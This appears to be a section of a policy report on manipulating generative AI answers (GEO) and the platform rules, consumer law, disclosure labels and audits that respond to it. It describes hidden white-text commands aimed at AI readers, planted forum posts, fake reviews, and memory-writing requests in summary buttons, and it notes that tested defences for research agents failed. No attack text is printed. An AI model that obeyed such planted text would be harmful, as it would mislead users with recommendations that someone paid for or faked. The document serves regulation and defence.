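Provenance records would help a developer trace a suspicious claim to its source and leave that source out of the next training run. They can't remove what the current model has already learned, and a record of a page's address doesn't show who wrote the text or paid for it. To find out whether a defence protects users, a developer would need to train two models on data containing the same planted text, apply the defence to only one, and compare their answers after post-training.

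## Platform rules, advertising law and disclosure

Companies that run generative engines can demote or remove a manipulative page, and governments can punish the business behind it. Both mostly rely on rules that predate these engines. The rules cover hidden commands and fake reviews fairly well, but they seldom ensure that readers of an answer learn who paid to influence it.

### What Google forbids

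On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition of spam that opens its web search spam policy. The earlier definition covered techniques for deceiving users or for manipulating Google's systems into ranking content highly. *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* (Schwartz) compares the two versions. According to *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026), Google described the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced.

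Google's policy still uses categories from conventional search, such as keyword stuffing and link spam, and none deals specifically with AI answers. These categories fit some of the camera maker's six actions better than others.

| What the camera maker does | Nearest category in Google's policy |
|---|---|
| Clarifies a page | None |
| Adds a true statistic | None |
| Invents a review | Possibly fraud, which includes intentionally false information about a business |
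| Hides white text | Hidden text abuse |
| Floods forums | User-generated spam |
| Edits an encyclopedia | None |

Google can also act against spam that fits no category. It looks for violations with automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. If the site keeps trying to evade the rules, Google may remove more of the site from the results or exclude it from features such as Top Stories.

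Sites removed from Google's search results used to keep appearing in its AI answers for a few days. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Glenn Gabe, a search specialist, checked a recently removed site and found that it had already disappeared from AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. This is only one person's test, but it suggests that Google has eliminated the delay.

These sanctions apply to the site that carries the text. If the camera maker floods a forum with posts, Google may demote the forum's pages but not the company's own site. The company loses some free promotion and the forum loses visitors.

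### Where the policy is vague

Google's guide for site owners warns against making separate pages for every way people might phrase a search, including the queries a search engine generates itself. Google treats this as scaled content abuse if the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI responses, but it has to infer that aim. Commercial optimisers work in a similar way, and a retailer could reply that the pages help customers, which would sometimes be true.

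Paid praise is harder to classify. Google forbids buying links that improve a site's ranking, but allows paid links that carry a tag marking them as paid, such as rel="sponsored". This rule made sense when buyers wanted the link itself. But a language model reads the words around the link, so a correctly tagged article can still lead it to recommend the product. If the article praises the product without linking to the seller, the rules on links don't apply.

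The phrase "inauthentic mentions" comes from Google's guide, which only describes seeking them as less helpful than it might seem. PPC Land (2026) misattributes the phrase to the spam policy, listing such mentions among the practices it prohibits. The policy's broad definition of spam could still cover them. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (2026) points out that nobody outside Google knows where the company draws the line between earned and engineered mentions.

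Google's site reputation policy covers third-party content that a site publishes mainly to exploit its own good ranking, such as a casino guide on a medical website. Google can impose a manual action on such pages, except in results for users in the European Economic Area, where it may instead rank them separately from the rest of the site. The European Commission has been investigating the policy since November 2025.

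### What is known about enforcement

Google released four spam updates between January and early October 2026. The March update took 19.5 hours to roll out, and Google did not disclose its target. Practitioners thought the August update targeted mass-produced AI text (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*). As of June, Google had not explained how it would enforce the clause on AI answers.

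The best-documented target is the self-ranking list, an article in which a company ranks the best products of some kind and puts its own first. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026) reports that a Google spokesperson acknowledged the tactic in April and said the company had protections against common forms of manipulation in Search and Gemini. Before Google announced any update in 2026, the search consultant Lily Ray had found that several software companies lost 30% to 50% of their search visibility within weeks. Search Engine Land reported that the losses were concentrated in sections of their sites that often held dozens or hundreds of such lists. Google did not confirm that it had penalised the companies.

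Ray later examined 100 searches for business software. When Google's AI answers cited a list whose publisher had ranked itself first, they left that publisher out of their recommendations 83% of the time. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, notes that Ray has a commercial stake in the subject. The result also needs a baseline, because if AI answers usually recommend only a few of the products in the lists they cite, many publishers would be left out without any penalty. Still, it clearly shows that a company can gain visibility without being recommended.

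Planted comments will be harder to police because they resemble ordinary advice and appear on pages that are useful to engines. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested three defences in their study of deep-research agents: excluding user-written pages, screening them with a language model, and checking the finished report for unsupported claims. None stopped the attack without making the reports worse. Google's history suggests that detection may take years. Google first penalised unnatural links by hand, then introduced an automated system called Penguin in 2012, and began using its SpamBrain system against link spam in December 2022.

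### Beyond Google Search

Google's policy does not cover ChatGPT or Claude. It also does not cover the requests that Microsoft found in summary buttons, which go straight to an assistant's memory. A Google penalty could still affect a site outside Google. Ray expects sites that fall in Google's results to lose visibility in other chatbots that draw on those results, probably including ChatGPT.

Microsoft's guidelines for Bing, unlike Google's, explicitly forbid prompt injection on web pages, with demotion or removal as possible penalties. In February 2026, Google and Bing warned site owners against keeping separate versions of their pages for AI crawlers, which both regard as cloaking. Caixin Global reports that in China, Tencent filters the material its Yuanbao chatbot uses, and Alibaba has an experimental fact-checking feature in Qwen. These technical measures can keep a page out of an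 answer without any finding that its owner broke a rule.

### China after the March broadcast

China's state broadcaster made the subject a law enforcement matter with its consumer-rights programme of 15 March 2026. The programme, which included the Apollo-9 wristband, reported that optimisation firms were flooding large platforms with promotional articles. CGTN (2026), the broadcaster's international channel, described the results as advertisements that looked like authoritative "standard answers".

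The next day, the State Administration for Market Regulation announced that it had started enforcement action over the programme's findings and would publish the results. The programme had also covered bleached chicken feet, unlicensed medical products and unsafe e-bikes. Most of the local investigations that Zhang (2026) describes in *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches* concerned those products. Inspectors also went to two marketing firms in Shenyang, but Zhang doesn't connect either firm to chatbots. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of action against GEO in particular.

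Most Chinese authorities and commentators think that existing law already covers the practice, according to GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, a legal commentary. The main laws divide the work as follows:

- The Advertising Law prohibits misleading claims and requires advertisers to identify advertising clearly.
- The Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers fabricated transactions, manipulated reputations and other conduct that distorts competition.
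- The Consumer Rights Protection Law gives buyers a right to truthful information.
- Rules from 2023 require providers of public AI services to assess their security and ensure that their output is lawful and truthful.

The last item could make the provider responsible as well as the seller. Zhao Binghao, a law professor, told Caixin in August 2026 that the advertising and competition laws were designed for traditional media, and that the definition of GEO abuse, the liability for it and the penalties all remained unsettled. Zhao recommends faster legislation, higher penalties and shared responsibility.

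Definitions matter because a rule about advertising products might not cover one service that Caixin describes, even if the service works. Optimisers meet listed companies and their public relations firms before an earnings announcement, find out what answers investors currently get from chatbots, and plant text that supports the company's preferred account. They charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter and guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask a chatbot will see that account. The guarantee is a sales claim, and it is hard to believe because chatbots' answers are unstable.

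In early 2026, participants in standard-setting meetings at a Chinese government research academy suggested adding clauses on AI data poisoning to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and rating the credibility of generative engine optimization (GEO) firms. The China Advertising Association and the platform Xiaohongshu also began work on standards and enforcement, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026).

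Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes judging each practice by whether it is truthful, transparent, legitimate and proportionate. A regulator might be able to object on proportionality grounds to a very large number of accurate pages, which would pass Martinez's four tests.

### Western consumer law and text for machines

Consumer law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom bans several of these tactics, regardless of the technology used. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and since October 2024 an FTC rule has specifically banned fake consumer reviews, including those written by AI. The rule also forbids companies from presenting review sites they control as independent, which would cover a chair retailer's fake buyer's guide.

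The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits fake reviews. It also prohibits traders from posing as consumers or paying for editorial content without disclosing the payment. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also bans fake reviews and lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

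An invented hiker's review is still unlawful if the camera maker wrote it for a chatbot, because the chatbot passes its claims on to buyers. The command hidden in white text is a more difficult case because it makes no claim about the camera and buyers don't see it. A regulator would have to show that the resulting recommendation misled people and that the command caused it, which is difficult when the same question can produce a different first choice an hour later. Competition law may suit this case better because it can protect the rivals that the command pushed down the list.

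The EU directive also requires search providers to disclose payments for a higher ranking. That rule covers payments to the provider. In GEO, the retailer pays an optimiser or a blogger instead, and the provider may not know about it.

### The argument for disclosure

Fake reviews are unlawful because they are false. Much paid influence is true, and the objection to it is that readers don't know about the payment. The argument for telling them goes like this:

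1. Paid influence on a recommendation is advertising.
2. People must be able to recognise advertising.
3. Someone who reads a generated answer can't recognise it.
4. Therefore someone must disclose it.

The opening claim is too broad. The chair retailer pays a copywriter to improve its product page, and the new page may change a chatbot's recommendation. The page is advertising in the ordinary sense, but any visitor can see that a shop is praising its own chair. Search engines don't label an unpaid result just because the site's owner hired an SEO firm, and if chatbots labeled every answer that drew on professionally written text, nearly all answers would soon carry the label. The claim is much stronger for material that looks independent, such as a sponsored review or a forum post by an employee. 404 Media has repeatedly reported on brands that plant inauthentic posts on sites that AI tools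 often cite.

The duty to make advertising recognisable has firm support in law. Wen, Zhang and colleagues base their argument on the FTC's requirement that businesses clearly label paid advertisements, and Chinese and European law impose similar duties. But under the FTC's guidance, an advertisement needs no label if nobody could mistake it for anything else. The rules also cover only commerce, so they would not apply to a propaganda network or to volunteers who edit an encyclopedia for a cause.

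Whether readers can recognise the influence depends on how the answer presents its sources. If a chatbot recommends a chair and links only to the shop that sells it, an attentive reader can guess that the view is the shop's. If it combines a sponsored review, two forum posts and a newspaper article into one paragraph, the reader has little chance of spotting the influence, even if the review was labelled as sponsored on its own page. Wen and colleagues argue that the persuasion then works through the model's reasoning, because the planted text affects which facts the model selects and which options it justifies. Chinese investigators found undisclosed paid promotion in chatbots' answers in late 2025, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Content Embeds Undisclosed Ads and Exposes Personal Data in China* (2025).

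So the conclusion holds for paid material presented as independent, but it doesn't settle who should act. The engine's operator controls the answer but usually doesn't know that a seller paid for the content, so a workable rule needs both of them to act. Sellers and publishers would mark paid content in a form that software can read, and engines would include the mark in the answer.

### Labels inside the answer

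In rough outline, Wen and colleagues propose that an engine look for clear signals, such as the rel="sponsored" tag, the tracking codes in affiliate links (which earn the publisher a commission), and machine-readable funding statements. The engine would show a label when a page with such a signal was in the model's context or supported an important claim. Wen and colleagues also want policymakers to extend FTC-style disclosure rules to generated answers.

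The paper considers the objection that no label can be fully reliable. A system that catches more hidden advertising will also wrongly label more answers that contain none, and research on sponsorship disclosure suggests that labels can reduce trust whether or not the content is true. The paper recommends that engine operators accept some missed cases to keep false labels rare, publish their error rates, and test the wording on users. The label could also include a note that a commercial connection doesn't make a claim wrong.

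Even a low error rate per page can produce many false labels, because each answer draws on many pages. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of innocent pages, and its errors are independent. In the logs that Amani and colleagues collected, ChatGPT received an average of 43 results per prompt and cited about six. If any flagged result triggers a label, the chance of a false label is 1 − 0.99⁴³, or 35%. If only cited pages count, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. The narrower rule is more practical, but it misses paid pages that influence an answer without being cited.

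More seriously, the signals come from people who are already honest. A chatbot's answer labels a sponsored review only if the blogger tagged it. Wen and colleagues recognise that companies which hide their motives can outperform those that advertise openly, and they want engines to demote sources of undisclosed influence. But an engine would first have to detect the payment, and the text may contain no trace of it. A regulator that can demand contracts and invoices is better placed to find it. Answer-level labels therefore depend on someone enforcing the duty to tag.

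Better filters would not make labels unnecessary, because a sponsored review can be accurate.

### Audits from outside

Regulators and researchers can track influence without access to an engine's internal systems. In the audit that Wen and colleagues propose, the auditor:

1. assembles questions from different subjects and types of request;
2. sends them to several engines every day for two weeks, then once a week;
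3. records the answers and citations;
4. calculates how often each site appears, how often it comes first and how long it stays, with a margin of error.

They put the cost at roughly $50 to $300, which covers only search fees for 10,000 to 30,000 queries. Auditing answers also means paying for the text the model generates, which raises their highest estimate to $975. At their prices, asking 500 questions a day for two weeks, or 7,000 queries, would cost about $51 on Gemini 3 Flash and $228 on GPT-5.4. Answers vary so much between runs that an auditor might want to ask each question ten times, which would raise the GPT-5.4 cost to about $2,300. A consumer agency could easily afford that, although results from a programming interface may not match what people see in the chatbot.

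Such an audit can show that a little-known chair suddenly appears in a third of answers, but not whether the retailer paid for that, planted false reviews or made a better chair. Auditors also need the provider's help to remove a page from the engine's results and test how much that page contributed.

Wen and colleagues therefore want providers to offer controlled test environments and publish aggregate reports on which sites they retrieve. They suggest building on the regulatory sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up, where companies test AI systems under official supervision. For ordinary users, they propose a panel that explains why an answer used its sources and a button that shows alternative evidence. Providers could add both without revealing the details of their ranking, but showing rejected pages would also give optimisers more to learn from.
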